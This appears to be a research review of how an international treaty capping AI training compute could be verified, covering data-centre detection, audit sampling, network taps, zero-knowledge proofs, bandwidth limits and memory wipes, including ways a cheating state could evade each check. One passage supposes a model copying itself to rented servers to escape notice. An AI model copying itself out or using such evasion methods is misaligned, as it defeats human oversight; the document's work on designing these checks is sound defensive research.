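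Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a database of 13 large US sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are public and local newspapers report on construction. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. Outsiders can also judge the size of at least some Chinese sites. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site.

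None of this tests whether outsiders could find a site that a government wanted to hide. The missing half of the world's computing mostly reflects the limits of a small research team, so it is weak evidence of how much a state could conceal.

#### Electricity and heat

An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines for such a site are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. A state could instead hide the power use by putting the data centre at another kind of industrial site. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre, and Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could place a data centre inside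 a power plant.

Smaller electrical loads are harder to tell apart from those of other users. A steady 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a university campus, and the US government has identified 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites in the country. Millions of commercial customers use about 100 kilowatts. Outsiders would also need the electricity company's records, which they could get only by agreement or espionage.

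Thermal images can show whether a known site is working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow range of temperature all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. In January 2026 the company SatVu released a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, which showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. The site is a bitcoin mine, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*. A similar image of an AI data centre would show that the machines were on, but not what they were computing.

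#### Hidden sites

A state that wanted to evade an agreement could put chips in a mine, disguise the building as a factory, or pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing one at the upper end would be difficult. This qualifies the more confident estimate for sites of 10,000, which comes with no stated assumption about how hard the owner is trying to hide them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that unusual hidden sites are easiest to notice while crews are building and maintaining them.

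Workers and suppliers can also reveal a hidden site. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' records and social media posts to find hidden ones. Governments could encourage whistleblowers by offering them protection and money. Wasil and colleagues cite the case of Merrill Lynch, where three insiders who revealed the misuse of customers' funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A determined government could prevent its staff from contacting foreigners, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, which need that government's consent. Smaller sites are harder to find in these ways because they employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

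### What the chips are computing

Even a complete list of large data centres would not show whether anyone had broken a training cap, because, as MIRI's *Summary* points out, most chips that run AI models can also train them. Some newer chips are specialised for inference and would probably be inefficient at pre-training, but a determined state might use them anyway.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long a forbidden run would take. They assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, because an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in this format, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume 50% utilisation, so each H100 contributes about 10^15 FLOP per second, and

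time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15).

For sixteen H100s, the formula gives the week and the two years on which the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters rests. A declared site with 100,000 H100s does about 10^20 FLOP per second. It would reach 10^24 in under three hours and 10^26 in about twelve days. The same formula gives the times for other clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? (Scher and colleagues) |
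|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Yes, hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

These times assume that the chips work together efficiently and have enough memory for the model, so a small cluster might be slower in practice or unable to train a large model.

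A lower cap on training computation is harder to enforce against hidden sites. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and nobody is sure that outsiders could find it. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to police, because a cheater would need about 10,000 chips for four months or a smaller cluster for years, but it would permit much more capable models. Better algorithms also help the cheater over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 chips for the same duration in two years. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but nobody knows whether they could find one with 1,100.

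A verifier has to check the training cap inside a declared site, because finding the building does not show how its chips are used. In the 90 days between updates of the draft's chip registers, a site with 100,000 chips could do more than 700 times the computation that the cap allows for one run, without adding a chip. It could also train a forbidden model in twelve days on 1% of its chips while the other 99% kept serving customers. From outside, the building and its power lines would look the same. An energy reading would give a rough ceiling on the total computation, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but at a large legal site that ceiling is far above the cap. Inside the site, instruments may be able to distinguish training from inference by power use.

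Data centre inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and read logs of what the chips had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds checks of the building's design for hidden rooms, which nuclear inspectors already make. Other inspectors could review code and interview staff at the developer's offices. Wasil and colleagues note that the operator could doctor the logs, or move the work to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. Counting chips alone would reveal little more about compliance with the cap than satellite images would, so most of the value of access depends on records that the operator cannot falsify.

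Outsiders sometimes learn about training without entering a site. A company that wants customers announces its new model, which reveals that a training run took place, though usually after it has finished. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so an intelligence service could notice where some of them went to work. These clues are much less useful for detecting a secret state project that releases nothing. Even for well-known commercial sites, Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using the chips, because the rental agreements are secret.

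### Finished weights

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, so the product of a training run that may have occupied a large data centre for weeks fits on a portable drive. Inference often uses 4-bit numbers, which would halve the file to 500 gigabytes. Sending the full terabyte would take a little over five minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft counts connected chips as one cluster, and just over two hours on a 1-gigabit office connection.

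Nobody can show from outside how many copies of a model's weights exist. A stored copy uses no power, gives off no heat and needs no special building. Copying does not change the original, so an inspector examining the developer's servers would find nothing missing. Wasil and colleagues chose their ten methods to find forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres, and none of them counts copies of weights. A whistleblower might know about one copy but not others.

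The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for monitoring computing power because chips are physical objects that governments can restrict, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. The argument is sound for training, which needs many chips, but weaker for a model that already exists, because running it takes far fewer.

Outsiders can still detect some models, such as those whose developers have published the weights. Serving a model to millions of people also takes thousands of chips, which outsiders may be able to locate. MIRI thinks that monitoring every copy of a deployed model would be difficult, but might be possible if developers kept the weights secure in a small number of data centres. The verifier would then have to control the copies from the end of the training run, because it could never be sure that a later search had found them all.

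Small-scale use is nearly as hard to detect as storage. The thirteen H100s that can hold a trillion-weight model would draw about 13 kilowatts, and at 4 bits per weight seven chips would be enough. A model that had copied itself to rented servers would need no new building, chip purchase or power line, and would appear only as a customer in a cloud company's records. The Board describes a system in which cloud companies would give a developer access to large-scale computing only after checking that it had notified the authorities. At first, this system would apply only to large training runs, so it would not require checks on a customer who rented thirteen chips for inference.

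## Protocols for checking that no forbidden training took place

To check compliance with a training cap inside a declared data centre, a verifier needs a way to test the operator's records. Researchers have designed protocols that do this without giving the verifier the model or its training data.

Nearly all of these protocols rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one bit gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A prover can therefore commit to a record by giving the verifier its hash, without revealing the contents. If the verifier later asks for the record, the prover cannot substitute another, because the hashes would not match.

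### Shavit's training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme of this kind. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would interrupt each AI chip at random moments and store a hash of the weights held in its memory. The random timing keeps the prover from preparing for the interruptions, which happen about once every ten days in Shavit's worked examples.

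The prover keeps a record of every training run, containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either where they are installed or at a neutral site, to look for tampering and read the hashes of model weights stored on them. For each hash, the prover has to produce a training record that leads to the hashed weights.

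The verifier tests the training record by repeating part of the run, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. It picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it trains from the earlier checkpoint with the recorded data and settings, then compares the result with the later one. Rounding differences build up during training, so a result passes if it is close enough. If the results pass, the verifier can use the record to calculate whatever the agreement limits, such as the total FLOP or the share of reinforcement learning.

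A large run is easier to catch than a small one because it leaves hashes on more chips. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then have to examine about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, any run that went well past 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the compute limit, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, would need about ten times as many.

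The scheme is weakest against a forged record. Shavit took the idea of repeating segments of training from "proof of learning", a method for settling who trained a model, and other researchers had already found forgeries that passed the original test. Detecting forgeries is harder for a treaty verifier, because the prover knows the true record and might use more computation on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to the data and settings before the run begins, when nobody knows what weights will result. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts produce the data. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. The scheme also needs security features that many chips already sold lack, and a way to tell when a chip is training a model, because laboratories use the same chips for climate models and other scientific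 work.

### How many records a verifier has to check

Suppose a fraction p of the prover's records is false. The verifier picks k records at random and recognises every false one it opens. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being honest, so all k picks are honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300, then 0.99^300 is about 0.049, and P is about 95%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula. Three hundred random samples work as well for ten billion records as for a hundred thousand, so a small auditing computer can check a very large data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, gives the probability for other sample sizes:

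| Records checked | Chance of catching a cheat if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The chance of catching a forbidden run therefore depends heavily on the share of records that are false, and also on the quality of each check. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips is 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, but only 0.1% of the work in a country with a million. If the verifier recognises only half of the false records it opens, 300 samples give it a 78% chance of detecting cheating when 1% of records are false, and it needs about 600 to restore that chance to 95%.

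Cankaya uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's concept of a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects to go undetected. It won't cheat when the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In an agreement on superintelligence, a government might think the gain enormous and the sanctions bearable, so a 95% chance of detection may not deter it. But repeated checks make detection more likely. With 100 checks a day, a party that falsifies 1% of records has a 37% chance of going undetected on the first day and about a six-in-a-million chance of going undetected for twelve days.

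The formula covers only records that exist, and an operator could keep honest records of its lawful work and none of a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes compute accounting to address this. The operator lists what every chip did, the verifier checks the list by sampling, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can do nearly 800 times the computation MIRI's cap allows, so the operator of a site that size would have to account for all but about 0.13% of its capacity. Nobody can yet estimate a site's real capacity that precisely, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led by researchers at RAND, lists this as an unsolved problem.

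### Network taps and the sealed room

Another way to deal with unrecorded work is to monitor the cluster's cables. A forbidden run is of little use to the prover unless its results can leave the chips that produced them, so a verifier who holds hashes of all outgoing data can ask the prover to explain any part of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world.

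The RAND-led study lists six layers of verification. Three are technical: taps, security features built into the chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence make up the other three, which rely on people and are the only ones available with little preparation. In principle each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. According to the study, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

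*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly rates rules on data centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its scheme needs simple, single-purpose devices inside data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to repeat sampled work. The report deliberately makes unfavourable assumptions, including that developers can train across many small sites with little loss and that a treaty would have to cover secret military and intelligence uses. This strengthens its conclusion, although serious effort from rival governments is itself a large assumption.

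Cankaya describes the architecture in the most detail. When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the question enters a group of servers over a cable, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A tap calculates hashes of all the traffic, without separating one message from another, and sends them out over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives prover and verifier the same stream of hashes, and both store it. The prover also keeps the traffic itself and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. It recalculates the hashes from its copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

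Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover loads the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings it ran with into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small sets of computers, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the model on the customer's question, and compares the result with the answer sent over the cable. Each also checks that the model is on an approved list and that the type of work was permitted. The sets compare their results, and only a short report in an agreed format leaves the room.

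Re-execution is a strict test only if repeating an honestly recorded computation gives exactly the same result. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, and the order affects the rounding. MIRI reports that if the operator records the settings that determine the order, an auditor can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware.

Much of the equipment is ordinary. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its exchange network. But a hostile government could compromise any tap now on sale, and nobody has tested the whole architecture, which Cankaya published as a draft to attract corrections. The design also depends on guards, cameras and radio sensors, because data could otherwise bypass the taps.

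Researchers disagree about whether to put the monitoring into the chips instead. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to make complex chips that two rival states would both trust, since researchers have altered chips during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope could hardly detect. Taps and fibre splitters avoid that problem because each side can inspect a piece of fused glass and needs to trust only its own computers.

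All of these checks examine training that has already taken place. Since a large site can exceed MIRI's cap within hours, an audit the next morning would find the violation only after the forbidden model existed. The threat of an audit may deter a government from starting the run, but it does not stop one that has accepted the risk of being caught. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold well below the legal limit, but this gives more warning only if the run takes longer than the interval between audits.

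### Inference-only verification and training verification

In inference-only verification, declared chips may run only finished models from an approved list, and any change to a model's weights is a violation. The verifier checks that every answer is one an approved model would have given. This is much simpler than training verification, where the verifier has to establish how much computation a run took, what data and methods it used, and whether it continued an earlier run. However, inference-only verification also stops lawful training, including training that would correct a model's faults. It would suit a complete halt, whereas the middle band in MIRI's draft and the rising ceiling in Plan A need training verification.

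Taps are also easier to install for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can run a large model, so the verifier can treat them as one unit and tap a cable that carries mostly prompts and responses. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap internal networks that carry far more data.

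The difference in traffic also makes a physical barrier possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. Text passes easily through a slow link, but one full set of corrections for a trillion-weight model, at one byte each, would take 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. Unlike an audit, this slows a forbidden run while it is happening, and the verifier does not need to see any code. How much it slows the run depends on how far developers can cut communication between chips, which they are trying to do for commercial reasons. There is little published evidence on this at frontier scale. Verifiers could also fill a machine's memory with random numbers and demand some of them back at short notice. If the machine answers correctly, its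 memory has no room for a half-trained model.

#### Why reading the code is not enough

If the verifier's own computers repeat the work, the verifier can read the program, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program trains a model. For example, a program might perform an unrelated calculation and start training only when that calculation ends. Classifying it correctly requires determining whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to practically any question about what a program does.

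Inspectors do not have to accept arbitrary programs, however. An agreement could allow only programs of limited length in a restricted language, or use a test that rejects some compliant programs. MIRI's draft takes the first approach by listing approved training methods. In practice, code can be obscure, training algorithms can be new to inspectors, and the verifier still has to read code that the prover regards as a trade secret.

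#### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a protocol in which the verifier limits the size of each piece of work instead of checking what the code does. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if its traffic splits into separate pieces, each with its own input and output below set sizes, and anyone holding the frozen model and its code could reproduce each output from its input with no more than a set amount of computation.

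Inference meets these conditions naturally. A model reads text as word fragments called tokens. A request with a million tokens is as long as several novels but takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the frozen model needs nothing else to produce the answer.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, along with running averages that the algorithm keeps for each weight. For Kimi K3, a large recent model, this training state would be roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, which is five to ten million times the size of the million-token request. If the state is part of the input, the piece of work exceeds the size limit. If it is not, the prover has to rebuild it from the frozen model, which takes all of the data and computation used in training so far. For a run on a trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now use in pre-training, that is about a million times the data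 in the million-token request and a similar multiple of its computation.

The paper argues that no data centre could pass the test while performing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass it. The verifier does not have to read any code, so the prover can repeat the sampled work on machines it controls and keep its methods secret. The gap of six or seven orders of magnitude leaves room for better algorithms and longer requests. The argument is much stronger for frontier runs than for light fine-tuning, because a run that changes only a small part of a model has less state to carry. It also depends on the taps capturing all the traffic, and on the limits staying tight as customers start sending models hours of video. A data centre full of finished models doing AI research would pass, because that work is inference.

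### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way for a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement might be "the model whose weights have this hash gave this answer to this question". The verifier runs a quick calculation on a short file from the prover. If the statement is false, the chance of the file passing is negligible. The verifier's computers never handle the weights, so neither side needs the sealed room. Cankaya considers such proofs a possible replacement for the room once the technology is ready.

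The obstacle is the amount of computation required. The research system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model. In a small 2026 experiment, proving that one token came from a particular model took more than a million times as long as computing it, although the models tested were very small. For training, the RAND-led study gives an overhead of about 500,000 times. Governance researchers have therefore usually set the method aside as promising but impractical.

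The dispute is about how many proofs an agreement needs. Proving every token would be impractical, because the overhead is a million-fold. With random sampling, the prover generates proofs only for tokens that the verifier selects afterwards, so a data centre that spent 0.1% of its computing on proofs could prove one token in a billion. Cankaya estimates from zkLLM's measured speed that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Extrapolating from tests on much smaller models, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computing for a model a hundred times larger.

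Critics reply that the million-fold figure is too low for long conversations, because the proof for one token has to cover everything the model read before it. A context of 10,000 tokens adds about four orders of magnitude. Defenders answer that the prover could hash the model's intermediate results as it goes and prove only the last step. But each false step could then hide more data, and a dishonest prover might expect to send out tens of terabytes instead of gigabytes before an audit caught it. That is several times the size of a trillion-weight model.

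Sampling answers the objection that proofs are too slow to be useful for inference, but two other objections remain. Most existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, and mistakes in proof software have in the past caused it to accept false statements.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to pre-training. Before the run, the developer commits to hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During the run, taps record the messages between servers, and the chips hash intermediate results at every step. The verifier then picks a step and some of the numbers in it at random. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves only that the chosen numbers follow from the committed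 ones. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the entries in a calculation were wrong, the errors would go undetected in a check of 4,605 numbers with a probability of about 10^-20.

Each proof also includes a running total of the FLOP used. If the developer has committed to a maximum, it cannot produce a valid proof for any training step that takes the total past that limit. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the extra work would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and custom verification chips six to ten years.

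These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The design leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Many frontier developers use all three. Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a model of even a million weights. If this cannot be done, they would have to redesign the protocol.

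### Checking the work without taking the secrets

A state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure, a conflict Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The relevant records contain customers' conversations, training data, unpublished algorithms and sometimes military work. A government that fears a rival's AI programme is unlikely to let that rival's computers read all this, even in a sealed room.

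Designers can limit how fast information leaks, though probably not to zero. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden signals, such as radio emissions or variations in power use, below a kilobit per second. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Limiting the leak rate therefore protects weights much better than ideas. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in the sealed room, where the verifier's machines handle the plain data. In the design, the prover's equipment receives each verdict and sends it on as a fresh signal, so that nothing hidden in its timing or light gets through. A deliberate malfunction could still pass on one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

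The parties would also have to agree on where to do the checking. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both parties trust, with no outside connections, and Harack and colleagues also favour a shared data centre. A shared site is easier to guard, but the prover has to send its secrets there. Cankaya prefers a room in each data centre, so that not even encrypted records leave the building, but each additional room is another place where the verifier's equipment might leak secrets.

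Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to resolve. A mismatch between a record and its re-execution may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If a verifier checked 3,000 records a day and one honest record in a thousand failed, it would face about three unexplained failures a day. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but always accepting malfunction as the explanation would let a prover cheat and use the same excuse. Cankaya recommends extensive testing beforehand to learn which faults are common, and an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage until investigators can identify the cause. An honest prover with faulty equipment would have to reveal more of its secrets than one whose machines work well.

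## Experiments that test the checks

Researchers have begun to test pieces of these protocols, some on real AI chips and some only in simulation. They have worked on limits to the speed of a cluster's links, network taps, exact repetition of recorded work, memory wipes and power readings. Most experiments used a handful of chips, so it is unclear whether the results hold at the scale of a frontier training run.

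### Bandwidth limits

Training needs fast links because developers run many copies of a model in parallel, each spread over its own group of chips. Each copy processes different data and calculates a correction for each weight. The copies average their corrections before the next step because otherwise they would become different models. At each step, a group therefore sends and receives about as much data as the model contains. Inference doesn't need this exchange because a group answering one customer does not depend on the groups answering others.

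*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections is 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each group of chips has to move more than 250 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips doing inference produces about 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 megabytes. Training therefore needs over a hundred thousand times as much traffic, and a limit between the two figures should block training but allow inference.

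Researchers working under Aaron Scher of MIRI tested this on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. When the servers trained a model together, they exchanged an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text inference used about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, produced bursts of up to 700 kilobytes a second. Video generation needed less because each clip takes so long to compute.

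They used these readings to set one alarm at 1 megabyte per second and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Image generation came within 30% of the first threshold at a very low request rate. A busy image service would need a looser limit, which would also leave more room for hidden training.

They then tried to evade their own alarm with a published training method in which the servers exchange updates much less often. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the alarm went off.

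Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a reasonable limit would slow training by, for example, 100 times, but their experiment measured traffic and did not time a run under a hard limit. Dividing their traffic totals by the limit gives a rough check. At 1 megabyte a second, the 10 terabytes of the ordinary run would take about 116 days to send, compared with less than an hour and a half at the speed they recorded. The 100 gigabytes of the evasive run would take about 28 hours, a slowdown of roughly 20 times.

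Developers have already trained models with little communication at smaller scales, and further progress could make bandwidth limits less effective. The largest such model appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

A limit also does not prevent training inside a single group of chips. By the formula used earlier for breakout times, 72 H100s would exceed 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's cap on further training of old models, in about 16 days without sending anything over a limited link. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference with a little conventional training, and some fine-tuning changes only a small fraction of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither and warn that both might be possible under the limit. This gap is serious because much recent progress has come from post-training.

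They describe their software as "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's machines, and the prover could alter what it reports. The engineering company Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter for a tray of chips, using network cards that have their own processors. This device is separate from the computers it limits, so a verifier could more easily inspect and seal it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite the prototype as evidence that the hardware is feasible, but do not say how much it slows training or inference.

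### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* contains the most detailed estimate of what taps would require at full scale. Cankaya and four co-authors make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In their estimate, 100,000 chips of the H100's generation each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The data centre sends every token to the customer separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, and the tap hashes each one.

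The site would then send out 40 gigabytes a second. Each year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of hashes, and the prover would have to keep the matching traffic, about 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the prover's archive would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Sending several tokens together and hashing longer stretches of traffic could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

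The taps are cheaper than the archive if they cover only the links to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, and that taps on the internal links between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. For a site with $3 billion of chips, that is less than about $300,000 for the outside links and $6 million to $45 million for the internal ones. The internal links carry so much traffic that the verifier would probably have to sample it. Many of the shortest links are copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap, and Cankaya expects a suitable device to need at least a year of development before manufacturing.

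The five researchers have simulated their device only in software, where it handled about 39 megabits a second. The hypothetical site would need about 8,000 times that, but specialised hardware is much faster. They calculate that twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit, taking up about 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000, could process 410 gigabits a second, which would be enough for the whole site. Companies already sell network cards and taps that run at such speeds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design and another group, Ulyssean, have built physical prototypes of verification taps.

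Calculations already show some weaknesses. A hash of a single token hides nothing, because the verifier could hash all of the about 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in advance and look up the match. With a specialised chip, the verifier could guess an ordinary phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens at a time, or 100 messages together, prevents both attacks.

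Signals hidden inside a model's answers are much harder to deal with. If a verifier accepts small rounding mismatches when it repeats the work, a prover could use that tolerance to send a message. In tests on weight theft, the leftover capacity was about 0.1 bits per token. At a fully used site with 200,000 chips, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the repeated work match the original exactly.

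### Repeating inference bit for bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that almost all of these rounding differences, which depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, have fixed causes. Many engineers had treated them as random noise. In tests on rented Nvidia chips, using two common inference programs without special settings, repeated runs under the same conditions agreed in every bit, even on different physical chips of the same model.

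The exceptions were some models stored in compressed whole-number formats, including Kimi K2 Thinking. One software routine for these formats adds partial results in the order they arrive, which is unpredictable. Another routine for the same format gave exact results.

To repeat an answer exactly, the verifier needs a record of:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format the operator used;
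- how the operator split the model across chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the number of requests the chips were processing together at each step, known as the batch size.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and it adds one whole number per step to the prover's records. It could also reveal hidden work, because an unreported request in the batch may alter the rounding of the others. But Cankaya found that the batch size made no difference to the result while the chips were reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request at that stage would not show in the answer.

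Repeating the work on a different kind of chip introduces rounding differences large enough to hide a change in batch size. A verifier therefore needs the same kind of chip as the prover or a way to imitate it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces how an Nvidia chip rounds each result. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched every value in a complete pass on an A100, and every value in the parts of the model tested on three other kinds of chip. On an H100 with a 100-token prompt, 38% of the values in one operation differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine, but the mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens.

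Software imitation is slow, but the verifier needs to repeat only a small random sample, such as 3,200 sequences a day of 6,000 tokens each. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, that is about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three server processors could do in a day at their normal speed. Ten times as many samples with much longer conversations would take about 275 processors. Cankaya advises multiplying both figures by at least ten to allow for the overhead of imitating the chips, so the verifier would need between about 30 and a few thousand processors, which is still few compared with the 100,000 AI chips at a large site.

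None of this extends to training yet. The calculation that corrects the weights often uses routines that run operations in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that predictable alternatives exist and that developers already prefer them for frontier training. The imitation program does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, and the tests covered only Nvidia chips. An earlier method for making results independent of batch size slowed a system by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports that the predictable software it uses for its V4 model loses very little speed.

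### Wiping memory

An operator might evade a bandwidth limit by training slowly inside one rack. At regular intervals, a verifier could destroy the half-trained model by making the operator fill the rack's memory with random numbers, return some of them on demand, and then reload only approved weights.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a version in which the verifier sends only a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate the random numbers that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for individual numbers and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Calculating a number takes longer than that, so a machine that had kept something else in that number's place could not reply in time. Sending the random numbers over the network would also work, but filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a rack would take two to three hours on a standard fast link.

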